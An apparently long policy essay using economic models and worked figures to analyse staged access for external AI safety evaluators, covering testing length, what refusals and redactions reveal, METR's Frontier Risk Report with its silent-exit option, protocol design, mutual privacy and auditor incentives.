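Suppose q is 10%, H is 9 and c is 0.02. A risk-neutral decision-maker tests until the remaining chance of danger falls below about 2.2%, which takes 16 days. A cautious decision-maker has a risk aversion of 0.2, the same as the cautious developer. It gives the loss of 9 a weight of about 25 but gives the small cost of each day almost the same weight as before, so it tests for 25 days. The table also shows what happens if the decision-maker bears only a third of the harm and other people bear the rest.

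| Attitude to risk | Share of the harm it bears | Days of testing | Chance of finding a danger | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | One third | 5 | 41% | 6.2% |
| Cautious | One third | 7 | 52% | 5.0% |
| Risk-neutral | All | 16 | 81% | 2.0% |
| Cautious | All | 25 | 93% | 0.8% |

Caution about harm always lengthens testing here, by nine days when the decision-maker bears all the harm but by only two when it bears a third. Making a risk-neutral developer responsible for the whole loss adds eleven days. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a developer is relaxed about risk because it offers a short window. The developer may be cautious, but most of the harm would fall on others.

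The loss from delay matters at least as much. If a competitor's upcoming release raised that loss from 0.02 to 0.1 a day, the cautious decision-maker that bears all the harm would test for eight days, and the risk-neutral one would not test at all. An evaluator that loses nothing from delay has the opposite bias and would never want to stop testing.

Longer testing reduces the risk of harm but gives more time for a leak. Suppose each day of access carries a 0.2% chance of a leak, or about 5% over 25 days, and a leak causes a loss of 9. For a party that bears all the losses from harm and leaks, this risk cuts the best length from 16 days to nine if the party is risk-neutral, and from 25 to 12 if it is cautious. The cautious party still tests for longer, but only by three days instead of nine, because it is more averse to leaks as well as to harm.

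The assumption that every day has the same chance of success favors long windows. Evaluators probably try their most promising ideas first, so they may find less on later days than the formula predicts. But if they have to build new methods, the third week may be more productive than the first. A plan can adjust to either pattern if it weighs the next day's likely benefit against its downsides instead of fixing the number of days in advance.

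### Can more time replace deeper access?

A cautious developer might offer a longer window to make up for shallower access. This works only up to a point, because some dangers are invisible at a given depth however long the evaluator looks. Suppose depth determines which dangers the evaluator could ever find, and time determines how many of those it does find. The chance of detecting a danger after t days at depth z is then

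(1 − e^(−3z)) × (1 − 0.9ᵗ).

| Depth of access | Most that unlimited time could detect | Days needed for 80% detection | Days needed for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 83% | 32 | Impossible |
| 0.77 | 90% | 21 | Impossible |
| 1.00 | 95% | 18 | 28 |

At the cautious developer's maximum depth of 0.59, an evaluator needs 32 days to reach 80% detection, compared with 18 at full depth. At 0.59, it can't reach 90% however long the stage lasts. Extra time can make up for limited depth fairly well if the evaluator requires only a moderate detection rate, but poorly if it requires a high one.

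The long window also has to put little burden on the developer. At 0.59 the cautious developer values access at zero, so it will refuse if 32 days of testing would delay a release, unless the evaluator offers something in return. The burden is much smaller if the evaluator starts while the developer is still training the model. But the evaluator will then be testing versions that differ from the final one, so it will have to repeat its most important tests at the end.

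### When the first recipient is a defender

Economists and computer scientists have recently modelled a related kind of staged access, in which a developer gives a powerful model to defenders before everyone else. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) considers a bank and an attacker who both use such a model to search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, but the attacker needs only one to get in.

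A policymaker chooses how long the bank has exclusive access to the model, and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for. Exclusive access gives the bank time to remove flaws, and liability pushes it to use that time. Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability, even when the bank has a head start. An attacker that expects quick repairs hurries to strike before the flaws are fixed, so the bank may spend more on extra defence than it saves by reducing harm.

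A longer window weakens this effect because more of the repair happens before the attacker gets access. In the case Gans concentrates on, where initial exposure is low, full liability is best once the window is long enough. But a long window also keeps the model from other users, so a shorter window with weaker liability can be better when wide availability is very valuable. Depending on these trade-offs, the best policy is to withhold the model, release it in stages or release it to everyone at once. If the model becomes better at finding flaws for both attackers and defenders, staged access is the best policy in more situations, but the best exclusive window isn't necessarily longer.

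*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a conference paper on security and game theory, treats the release of an AI model as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the others respond. The AI company, or lab, commits to a release window, which determines what capabilities a defender and an adversary have at each time as they compete. The defender's welfare depends on the gap between its capability and the adversary's, not on the level they share. If both get the model at the same time, the defender may have to work harder just to be as well off as before. Releasing the model to the defender first opens a gap in its favor, and the lab chooses the window by weighing this benefit against the drawbacks of delay.

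*The Oracle's Gambit* criticises existing safety frameworks for deciding whether to release a model but not when. This criticism applies to audits too, but the models' results don't carry over directly, because a defender uses early access to repair its own systems, while an auditor uses it to learn whether the model is dangerous. What the auditor learns may change the decision to release the model at all.

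The right length therefore differs as well, because one serious finding may be enough to stop a release, but defenders may have to find every flaw to prevent a breach. Suppose a bank's software has ten flaws and the bank has a 10% chance per day of finding each one. Its chance of finding all ten within 20 days is only 27%, so an attacker will probably still have a way in. An auditor that looks for any of ten separate dangers in a model, with the same daily chance for each, has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one within five days. An audit can thus be long enough to justify a warning but much too short for the people who have to act on it.

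An auditor also has different incentives from the bank in Gans's model, which works hard because it would have to pay for a breach. An auditor that misses a danger suffers no breach itself, so it needs another reason to use its time well, such as its reputation or liability for a careless report. There is also no race with the attacker as long as only the auditor has the model. If something leaks, the race resumes, and the attacker may have a head start on defenders who have received nothing.

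In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), the early stage is closer to an audit, because it is meant to produce information. A developer can release a system to everyone or first test it on a limited group of users. With m testers, the chance of learning about the system's risks is (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of testers that would make learning certain and α is less than 1. Because α is less than 1, each additional tester raises that chance by less than the one before. If α is 1/2, for example, a quarter of κ gives an even chance of learning.

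In a model by Guerreiro and colleagues, developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe what they believe. Taxes based on harm then fail to produce the right amount of testing, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. The paper proposes a two-stage rule instead. The regulator either permits release or requires a limited test, and after the test it decides whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it. This rule achieves the best outcome for society without the regulator learning what the developer believes.

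In this model, the developer hides a belief about harm rather than an attitude to risk, but the solution might work for attitudes too. If a rule sets the depth and length of a review according to how dangerous the AI system appears, nobody has to find out whether the developer is bold or cautious. The regulator can impose such a rule because a developer must comply to release its system. An evaluator that works by agreement cannot impose it, so a cautious developer that finds the required depth of 0.77 too risky can refuse.

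## What do refusals, redactions and withdrawals reveal?

When a developer can refuse a review, others have to interpret the refusal. According to a famous argument in economics, they should assume the worst. The argument follows from its assumptions, but few of them hold for access to AI models.

### Why silence can look like guilt

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with a seller of apples. Buyers know a box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but doesn't have to state it. If the box held three apples, the seller could truthfully promise at least three, so a seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Likewise, a seller who promises at least six must have exactly six.

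Now take four developers whose models would get safety ratings of 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each knows its own rating and wants the public to believe it is as high as possible. The public knows the four ratings but not which developer has which. (The worked figures in this section are original calculations.)

| Ratings of the silent developers | Rating the public infers from silence | Who gains by publishing |
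|---|---|---|
| 80, 60, 40, 20 | 50 | 80 and 60 |
| 40, 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

Good developers publish so that they won't be judged as average. This lowers the average among those who stay silent, so the better ones among them publish too, until only the worst remain silent and can be identified by it. Economists call this process unravelling.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" towards anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. The proof requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something.

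In a variant, the buyer has time to examine only some of the data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. An evaluator with time to read only ten of a developer's fifty incident reports is in the same position if the developer picks the ten. It should assume that the other forty are no better than the worst it has read, and it would learn more by choosing the ten itself.

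### Why some developers stay silent

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose publishing a report helps a developer's competitors, which hurts the developer as much as losing 15 rating points. The developer rated 40 would be left with 25 if it published, but it gets 30, the average of 40 and 20, if it stays silent like the developer rated 20. It therefore stays silent, and the public can't tell the two apart. The developers rated 80 and 60 still publish.

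Ronald Dye gave another reason in 1985: the public may not know whether there is anything to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who announces high quality but says nothing about low quality, so buyers can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. Suppose publishing is free again, but half of all developers have no rating and can't prove it. The developers rated 40 and 20 can hide among the unrated, and the public infers a rating of about 43 from silence, more than twice what the developer rated 20 deserves.

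When a developer publishes no result for a dangerous-capability test, outsiders can rarely tell whether it never ran the test or ran it and disliked the result. A refusal to give an evaluator access is even harder to interpret than a refusal to publish, because the developer may not know what the evaluator would find.

Grossman also considers products whose quality nobody can verify, although buyers can see whether they break down. The seller can offer a warranty, and buyers conclude that a seller who offers less than full cover is trying to mislead them. A developer could similarly promise to pay for any harm its model causes. But this works only if the seller doesn't mind carrying the risk. If there is a 5% chance of a loss of 9, a full warranty costs the bold developer of the running example 0.45 and the cautious one 1.13. A risk-neutral customer would pay only 0.45 for the cover, so the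 cautious developer won't offer it, even if its model is just as safe.

Silence can also persist because the audience is too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then acted on what they knew. The experiment also recorded what each side expected. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld depended closely on how they thought receivers would act, and those beliefs were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

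If the public made the same mistake with the four developers and read silence as a rating of 45, the developers rated 40 and 20 would both stay silent. The public would overrate them by 15 points on average.

AI auditing provides little feedback, because reviews are few and the public may never learn whether a company that refused one had something to hide. A VoxEU column concludes from this research that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. When a developer refuses access to an AI model, people could read too much or too little into the refusal, because a cautious developer has innocent reasons to refuse that a simple laboratory game leaves out.

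### What a refusal means when caution is private

Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous and that their developers always refuse deeper access. The other 80% are safe, but 40% of their developers also refuse, out of caution. Of every 100 requests, 20 then meet a refusal from the developer of a dangerous model and 32 from the cautious developer of a safe one. The probability of danger after a refusal is

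0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.20/0.52,

or 38%. If everyone knew that all developers were bold, only those with dangerous models would refuse, and a refusal would prove danger.

Private caution therefore makes concealment easier, because the public has to allow a 62% chance that a developer with something to hide is innocent. This allowance also protects innocent developers, since a public that wrongly believed all developers were bold would condemn the 32 cautious ones along with the 20 dangerous ones.

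| Share of safe developers that refuse | Chance of danger after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 70% | 26% |
| 100% | 20% |

When safe developers refuse out of caution, a refusal becomes weaker evidence of danger, and the first few such developers account for most of this effect. If only one safe developer in ten refuses, the chance of danger after a refusal is already 29 percentage points lower than if none did.

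A refusal reveals less if some developers don't know that their models are dangerous. If half of the developers with dangerous models grant access for this reason, a refusal raises the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 24%.

After a refusal, a smaller request helps to separate cautious developers from those with dangerous models. In the running example, suppose that a third of the original access would still expose the danger. The 20 developers with dangerous models refuse again, but all but four of the 32 cautious ones accept because less is at stake. Of the 24 developers that refuse twice, 20 (83%) therefore have dangerous models. If the smaller stage isn't deep enough to find the danger, developers with something to hide will accept it too, and the evaluator will learn nothing from the answer.

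### When the audience is unpredictable

A cautious developer may also stay silent because it can't predict how people will react to a finding. In *Silence is safest*, Bond and Zeng (2022) study firms that dislike risk and don't know what their audience wants.

Suppose an evaluation shows that a model is extremely good at finding software flaws. That would please customers who want a powerful tool and alarm a regulator, while a very poor result would disappoint the customers and reassure the regulator. Suppose also that publishing either result brings the developer a gain of 3 or a loss of 3 with equal probability, plus 0.2 in credit for openness. The bold developer publishes because it gains 0.2 on average. The cautious developer values publication at −0.65, so it stays silent. A silent developer could have either extreme result, so customers and regulators both assume something in between,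 and the developer gets about 0 from either audience.

In Bond and Zeng's model, firms with middling results can safely publish them, so silence points to an extreme result rather than a bad one. In *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of an earlier version, they explain that an unpredictable audience isn't enough to keep firms silent. Risk-neutral firms would care only about their average payoff from disclosure, so those with the highest average would disclose first and start the usual unravelling. Firms disclose less the more they dislike risk, but they disclose more if the audience dislikes risk.

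Bond and Zeng cite studies showing that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely, and that the highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene ratings. These patterns fit the theory, but a famous school may also stay silent because everyone already knows it is good.

Withheld information can even be good news. *Voluntary disclosure and risk sharing* (Suijs, 2001) models firms that are unsure how an investor will respond and use disclosure to redistribute risk. In one equilibrium, they disclose relatively bad news and withhold relatively good news.

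### When the evaluator goes quiet

An evaluator can decline to publish its findings, or leave before it has any. What the public should infer depends on who could have stopped publication. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious problem in 20% of its reviews. To protect its reputation, it withholds a quarter of the other reviews because they were too shallow to defend.

If the developer has a veto and blocks every serious finding, the public doesn't see 40 of every 100 reviews. The evaluator found a serious problem in 20 of those 40, so an unpublished review has a 50% chance of containing a serious finding. If the developer has no veto and the evaluator publishes every serious finding, an unpublished review means the evaluator found no serious problem. The public can't interpret an unpublished review without knowing the terms of the agreement.

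The evaluator's attitude to risk also affects what its silence reveals. An evaluator that cared little about its reputation would publish every clean review, however shallow, so its silence under a veto would prove that it had found something serious. A cautious evaluator might also withhold a clean review because it was shallow, so its silence can't show whether the developer blocked a serious finding.

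Even if a developer can't veto what an evaluator publishes, the evaluator may keep quiet to protect its access. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access and free use of their models. An evaluator that takes no fee for its risk assessments could still lose such benefits.

A withdrawal is hardest to interpret when nobody announces it, because people can't ask why a review ended if they never knew about it.

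### A report that companies could quietly leave

METR gave companies this kind of exit in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

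| Part of the process | What a company could do | What it couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of non-public facts | Redact or anonymise information about itself | Approve or reject the public report as a whole |
| Courtesy draft, a week before the planned publication date | Send comments, which led to minor edits | Block publication |
| Silent exit | Leave for any reason without a public announcement | Leave silently after approving any of its non-public information |

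The order of these steps limited the companies' control. A company could read its private report before deciding whether to stay, but it had to commit before seeing the public one.

When developers can leave silently, readers who see four companies on the list of participants can't tell whether a fifth left. Suppose an evaluator invites half of all developers and they all join. One in five receives a damaging private report and leaves, while the rest stay. If serious problems are just as common among the developers it didn't invite, a third of the developers missing from the list have them, but readers can't tell which ones.

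| Developer | Chance of a serious problem if exits are public | Chance if exits are silent |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 0% | 0% |
| Left | 100% | 33% |
| Never invited | 20% | 33% |

Letting companies withdraw silently shifts suspicion from those that leave to those that never took part. It can also make an industry-wide report too optimistic, since the companies with the worst results are the most likely to be missing.

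METR says it offered the silent exit because its work depends on strong relationships with companies. For the same reason, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

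Readers will find it harder to allow for claims that METR left out than for redactions, because an omitted claim leaves no visible gap in the text. METR's candour helps readers see the direction of the pressure, but not how much effect it had.

### How much is a redaction statement worth?

METR said at the top of its report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR decided what counted as important. The companies also removed several interesting details that *supported* its main claims, and METR didn't qualify its statement to reflect this. Readers may therefore think that METR had less supporting evidence than it did, whereas people usually worry that redactions hide evidence against a report's conclusions.

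The value of such a statement depends on how often the evaluator would flag an important removal. Suppose companies remove something important from 20% of reports. If the evaluator flags 90% of these removals, an unqualified statement lowers the chance that something important is missing from 20% to 0.02/0.82, or about 2%. If it flags only half, to preserve its relationships, the chance falls only to 0.10/0.90, or about 11%.

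Readers can judge redactions better if they know how many there are. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR saw five passages that were missing from the public version, and it disclosed that number. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI goes further by letting Apollo explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

Visible gaps may also make people more suspicious. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* tests experimentally whether people become more sceptical about missing information when they can see what else the sender revealed. Investors might wonder, for example, why a firm has published its results for New York City but not for Boston. If people reason this way, a blacked-out passage in a detailed report will worry them more than a report that never appears, even though the missing report may hide much more.

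### Was the silent exit worth it?

The silent exit probably made cautious companies more willing to join. Using the running example's numbers, suppose a company that takes part has a 95% chance of gaining 1 in credibility and a 5% chance of losing 9 because the evaluator publishes something damaging. The bold company values taking part at +0.50 and the cautious one at −0.39. If a company can leave quietly after a damaging private report, it gets 0 instead of losing 9. The values then rise to +0.95 and +0.94, so both companies join.

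METR gained a lot from the companies' participation. It says they gave it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations had offered. In its progress report, METR adds that the depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that previous projects had needed. Companies also privately reported some of the incidents it studied. A company that left would still have had METR's private report and could have fixed the problems described in it.

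But the exit appeals to companies in this example because it keeps the damaging 5% of results from the public. Without it, only bold companies would join, but the public would see their results. The exit also gives companies leverage, because a company that dislikes the evaluator's choice of facts can threaten to withdraw all of its information if it hasn't yet approved any. A commenter on METR's post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

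This imbalance may have shrunk since then. By October 2026 Anthropic had accepted that it couldn't veto METR's findings, so at least one company would accept stricter terms than the pilot's. It might not have accepted them in February, since by October METR had a longer record and the attack on Hugging Face had increased the pressure on companies to let outsiders in.

Letting companies withdraw silently seems defensible for a first exercise. METR couldn't make anyone take part, and it told readers that companies could withdraw this way so that they could allow for it. The case for doing it again is weaker, because companies can now judge the risk of taking part from a finished report. METR could also give readers much of the missing information by stating how many companies had started, though with so few developers at the frontier, readers might guess which one had left.

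METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and its terms would show whether companies still insist on being able to withdraw without public disclosure. METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November, includes reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report but no second Frontier Risk Report. The list also leaves out the first Frontier Risk Report, so the omission is no evidence that companies refused to take part a second time.

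## How can a staged access protocol be designed?

A developer and an evaluator can avoid many disputes by agreeing on the whole course of a review before it starts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists four subjects for such an agreement: access rights, security and information handling, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection for evaluators. It also notes that the parties can't foresee every kind of access the evaluator will need, but granting new access too quickly may expose sensitive systems before the developer has safeguards in place.

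A staged protocol sets how access will expand instead of trying to list everything in advance. The protocol in this section is original but draws on the theory and agreements already described. Its numbers and the section's other worked figures without a cited source are original calculations.

### Terms to settle before the first day

The review should begin with a stage small enough for both bold and cautious developers to accept, such as a third of the stake in the running example. This stage should still include something an opportunist would want, such as detailed incident records, and the developer should log every use of them. It shouldn't include unsupervised access to a model without refusals. Starting this small makes the review shallow, so the evaluator shouldn't endorse any conclusion yet.

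The parties then write down the conditions for passing each gate. These should not depend on the findings, so that an evaluator needn't worry, as SecureBio might at Anthropic, that a harsh review will count against it. The next stage could open once the logs show no misuse and the evaluator has delivered its report on time. To commit the developer too, the protocol could require it to pay a deposit that it gets back only by opening the stage. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation for disputes over access, which would keep a disagreement about whether the evaluator has met a condition from stalling the review.

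A binding gate can force a developer to take a gamble it dislikes. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 5% of evaluators are opportunists who all leak at the first stage. If the developer detects half of the leaks, a first stage with no detected leaks raises the cautious developer's value for full access from −0.39 to +0.24. If it detects only one in ten, the value rises only to −0.27, and the cautious developer would regret having promised to continue.

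Access should also grow slowly enough that an opportunist gains nothing by waiting. If the opportunist's discount factor is 0.8, access can grow by at most 25% per stage, so going from a third to full access takes five increases. The limit has to apply to what the evaluator could take, not to how many people or days it gets. It must also stop the developer from opening everything after one good stage. With stages of 20 business days, full access opens only after 100 business days. That is too slow for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, so the agreement needs a separate emergency procedure, limited to the records of the incident.

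If the evaluator deliberately misuses what it has seen, its access ends. Accidents call for a milder response, because an honest evaluator with a 2% chance of an accident at each of six stages has an 11% chance of at least one. METR accidentally exposed some evaluation data in 2026, and a rule that ended access after any mistake could have deprived developers of one of their most experienced evaluators. The agreement can instead suspend access after an accident until the evaluator has fixed the cause. Someone other than the developer should decide whether a breach was deliberate, since a developer that expects a damaging report has a reason to claim that it was. The evaluator should also keep the right to publish what it has already found. An opportunist may exploit the milder treatment of accidents by passing off a theft as one.

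Finally, the evaluator publishes its conclusions with the number and kind of redactions, and says whether any redaction affects those conclusions. The public also learns if the review ended early. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that evaluators published in September, likewise calls for transparency about methods, findings, the nature of the access and the broader terms.

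Some cautious developers will refuse to take part on these terms, which is why METR let companies leave its pilot silently. A fixed delay before publication might persuade them to take part. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a damaging report, which would mean a loss of 9 for the developer, or only 3 if it could fix the problem first. With the delay, the cautious developer's value for taking part rises from −0.39 to +0.70. The public would still learn about the problem, but only after the delay.

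| Stage | Share of the full stake | What opens the next stage | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | Clean logs and a report on time | The terms of the review, and any early end to it |
| 2 to 5 | 42%, 52%, 65%, 81% | The same conditions at each stage | Also what it has examined and what it has not |
| 6 | 100% | | Also its conclusions, with the number and kind of redactions |

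The evaluator must be free to warn of a serious danger at any stage. Otherwise, a developer could hide a discovery by keeping the review shallow. Both types of developer follow the same schedule, so accepting it doesn't reveal that a developer is bold. This weakens the ratchet effect, but the evaluator also learns less about which type of developer it is dealing with.

### Asking whether a deal is possible

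Before they negotiate, the developer and the auditor could each give a neutral intermediary their private limit on the depth of access. The intermediary would tell them only whether the limits are compatible. If they aren't, the two sides avoid months of talks, and neither learns the other's exact limit.

In the earlier example of depth, the cautious developer accepts up to 0.59 and the bold one accepts up to full access (1.00). An undemanding evaluator needs at least 0.54, and a demanding one needs at least 0.77. If everyone tells the truth, the intermediary answers "yes" to every pairing except the cautious developer with the demanding evaluator.

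However, the parties must still negotiate after a "yes", which gives them a reason to lie. Suppose every evaluator insists on a depth of 0.77 unless the developer knows it would accept less. A bold developer that reports its limit honestly then agrees to 0.77, which it values at 0.41. If it instead claims a limit of 0.59, it learns from a "yes" that the evaluator is undemanding and can hold out for 0.54, which it values at 0.71. If the answer is "no", it loses the deal. Lying is therefore the better choice if the developer thinks the chance of an undemanding evaluator is above about 58%. An undemanding evaluator has a similar reason to claim that it needs 0.77. If both lie, the intermediary reports no overlap, even though any depth from 0.54 upwards would have suited them.

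The parties can remove the temptation to lie by fixing the depth first, for example according to how dangerous the model appears. Each then tells the intermediary privately whether it accepts that depth. In a single round neither can gain by lying, because its answer can't change the terms. But no single depth suits all three workable pairings. The demanding evaluator refuses 0.57, and the cautious developer refuses 0.77. If the intermediary tried 0.57 and then 0.77, the undemanding evaluator might reject the shallower depth, hoping to get the deeper one. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem describes a related difficulty in bargaining over prices.

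The protocol must also prevent the parties from asking repeatedly, because ten yes-or-no answers could let one side locate the other's limit to within a thousandth of the range. Developers may distrust the intermediary, but the protocol doesn't strictly need one. The computer scientist Andrew Yao showed in 1982 how two people can find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth to anyone, and the same kind of calculation can compare two limits. This keeps the limits that the parties report secret, but doesn't ensure that they report them honestly.

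### Lowering the chance of a leak

The chance of a leak has been fixed so far. A tool that lowers it helps a cautious developer without requiring anyone to find out how cautious that developer is. If the chance of a leak fell from 5% to 2%, the bold developer's value for full access would rise from 0.50 to 0.80, and the cautious developer's from −0.39 to +0.40.

Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean teams" used in company mergers, which study confidential documents but take no part in decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict of interest. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly.

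A more ambitious option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides the data and programs inside it even from the machine's operator. An evaluator could test a model inside an enclave without being able to copy the model, and the developer couldn't read the tests.

The last point matters because evaluators have secrets too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines a privacy problem as a case where one party needs information that the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual when this happens in both directions. For example, an evaluator may need to see training data that the developer wants to hide, while the developer wants to monitor the evaluator's activity to check that it stays within the agreed bounds. That monitoring may reveal test questions that the evaluator wants to keep private.

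A developer that sees the test questions could train its models on them, and questions about cyberattacks may themselves be dangerous. Even knowing the test method can be enough to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues recall that Volkswagen's cars had software that could detect an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

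Evaluators usually test models through an interface on the developer's own servers, so they have to trust the developer's promise not to record the questions. When the creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning test evaluated OpenAI's o3 model, they used a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set rather than rely on such a promise. Brundage and colleagues want developers to commit not to view, keep or train on test material without the evaluator's consent. They also suggest planting recognisable items in the tests so that evaluators can later detect whether a model has trained on them.

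A developer that doesn't know the tests cannot help to improve them. After an early audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give evaluators more information about the model. Evaluators might then waste time rediscovering what the company already knows, but they would be more independent.

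Enclaves aren't yet ready for this work with frontier models. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tested a system for mutually private evaluation on advanced Nvidia chips, but only with small models not in commercial use. Bucknall and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration that could run only standard benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can depend on them.

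Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed protect the model but let its owner see the whole audit. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that would let a developer prove to an evaluator that it wasn't recording the evaluator's queries. They suggest a trusted intermediary who would see the entire evaluation and tell each side what it needs to know. This needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and the intermediary would hold both sides' secrets.

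### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

Good terms can't make up for a bad choice of evaluator. Suppose three honest evaluators would raise an alarm if they estimated the chance of danger to be above 10%, 20% and 40% respectively, and a review is equally likely to produce any estimate between 0 and 50%.

| Evaluator's threshold | Reviews that lead to an alarm | Average chance of danger when it stays silent |
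|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 5% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% |

A developer that knows these thresholds and wants a clean report will hire the evaluator that waits for 40%. The alarm rate is then 20%, compared with an average of 53% for an evaluator drawn at random, even though no evaluator has lied or lowered its standards. If the public doesn't know the threshold, it will put too much trust in the absence of an alarm. Evaluators could publish their thresholds, but that would also help developers pick the evaluator least likely to raise an alarm. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer solves the problem more directly.

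Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested such a reform in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have their pollution audited, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves. In a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, the researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. They had other people repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year paid auditors more for accurate readings.

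Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, apparently because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

This is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt audits, and that a reform can work. It doesn't show how much each part of the reform achieved, because the researchers introduced several together. Pollution is also much easier to check than the danger of an AI model, and a second team can measure the same chimney without learning any secrets. A second evaluator of an AI model needs its own access to the model, which adds another chance of a leak. If each evaluator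 brings an independent 5% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak with two evaluators is 9.75%, which is barely within the bold developer's limit of 10% and far above the cautious developer's limit of 3.5%.

Randomly assigning evaluators also conflicts with staged access, because an evaluator who is new to the company may have to start at the first stage. A developer that can keep the same evaluator benefits from the trust they have already built. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends considering rotation, which can stop evaluators from becoming too familiar with a company. A compromise is to rotate individual staff but keep the same evaluating organisation, or to let evaluators carry a clean security record over to the next developer.

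### Paying evaluators to be good

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) studies how a government could pay AI auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad ones. An auditor can invest in better tools, which lowers its payoff by 1. In the main example, an auditor that invests has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while one that doesn't invest catches none. Companies see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to be safe.

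A government bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company an auditor catches fails because it doesn't reward auditors for deterring unsafe behavior. If companies behave safely whenever they face a good auditor, a good auditor never earns the bounty and gets a payoff of −1, while a poor auditor gets 0. Auditors then stop investing, and companies become unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant" incentives instead. The government pays every auditor 1.2 per company, and takes the payment back if it finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. A good auditor that deters its client now ends up with 0.2, and a poor one still has 0. In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers, bounties had almost no effect. Vigilant payments led many auditors to invest when companies would otherwise take risks that society would prefer them to avoid.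 They also slowed some companies down when the risks were too low to justify it.

The payment doesn't work in a market where companies ignore their auditors. If every company is unsafe whatever the auditor does, a good auditor ends up with about −0.57 and a poor one with 0. The model also assumes that audits are compulsory and that the government later notices missed dangers. The benefits are weaker with ten companies than with fifty, which matters because only a few companies build frontier models. Companies in the model don't fear that an auditor will leak their secrets, so it can't be used to predict how the payments would affect access.

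Taking money back from evaluators that miss a danger would make them more willing to raise an alarm. In the first alarm example, the risk-neutral evaluator had a threshold of 20%. If it also had to return 1.2 after a miss, its threshold would fall to about 16%. This penalty may be worthwhile for very dangerous models, but it would make an already cautious evaluator even more cautious.

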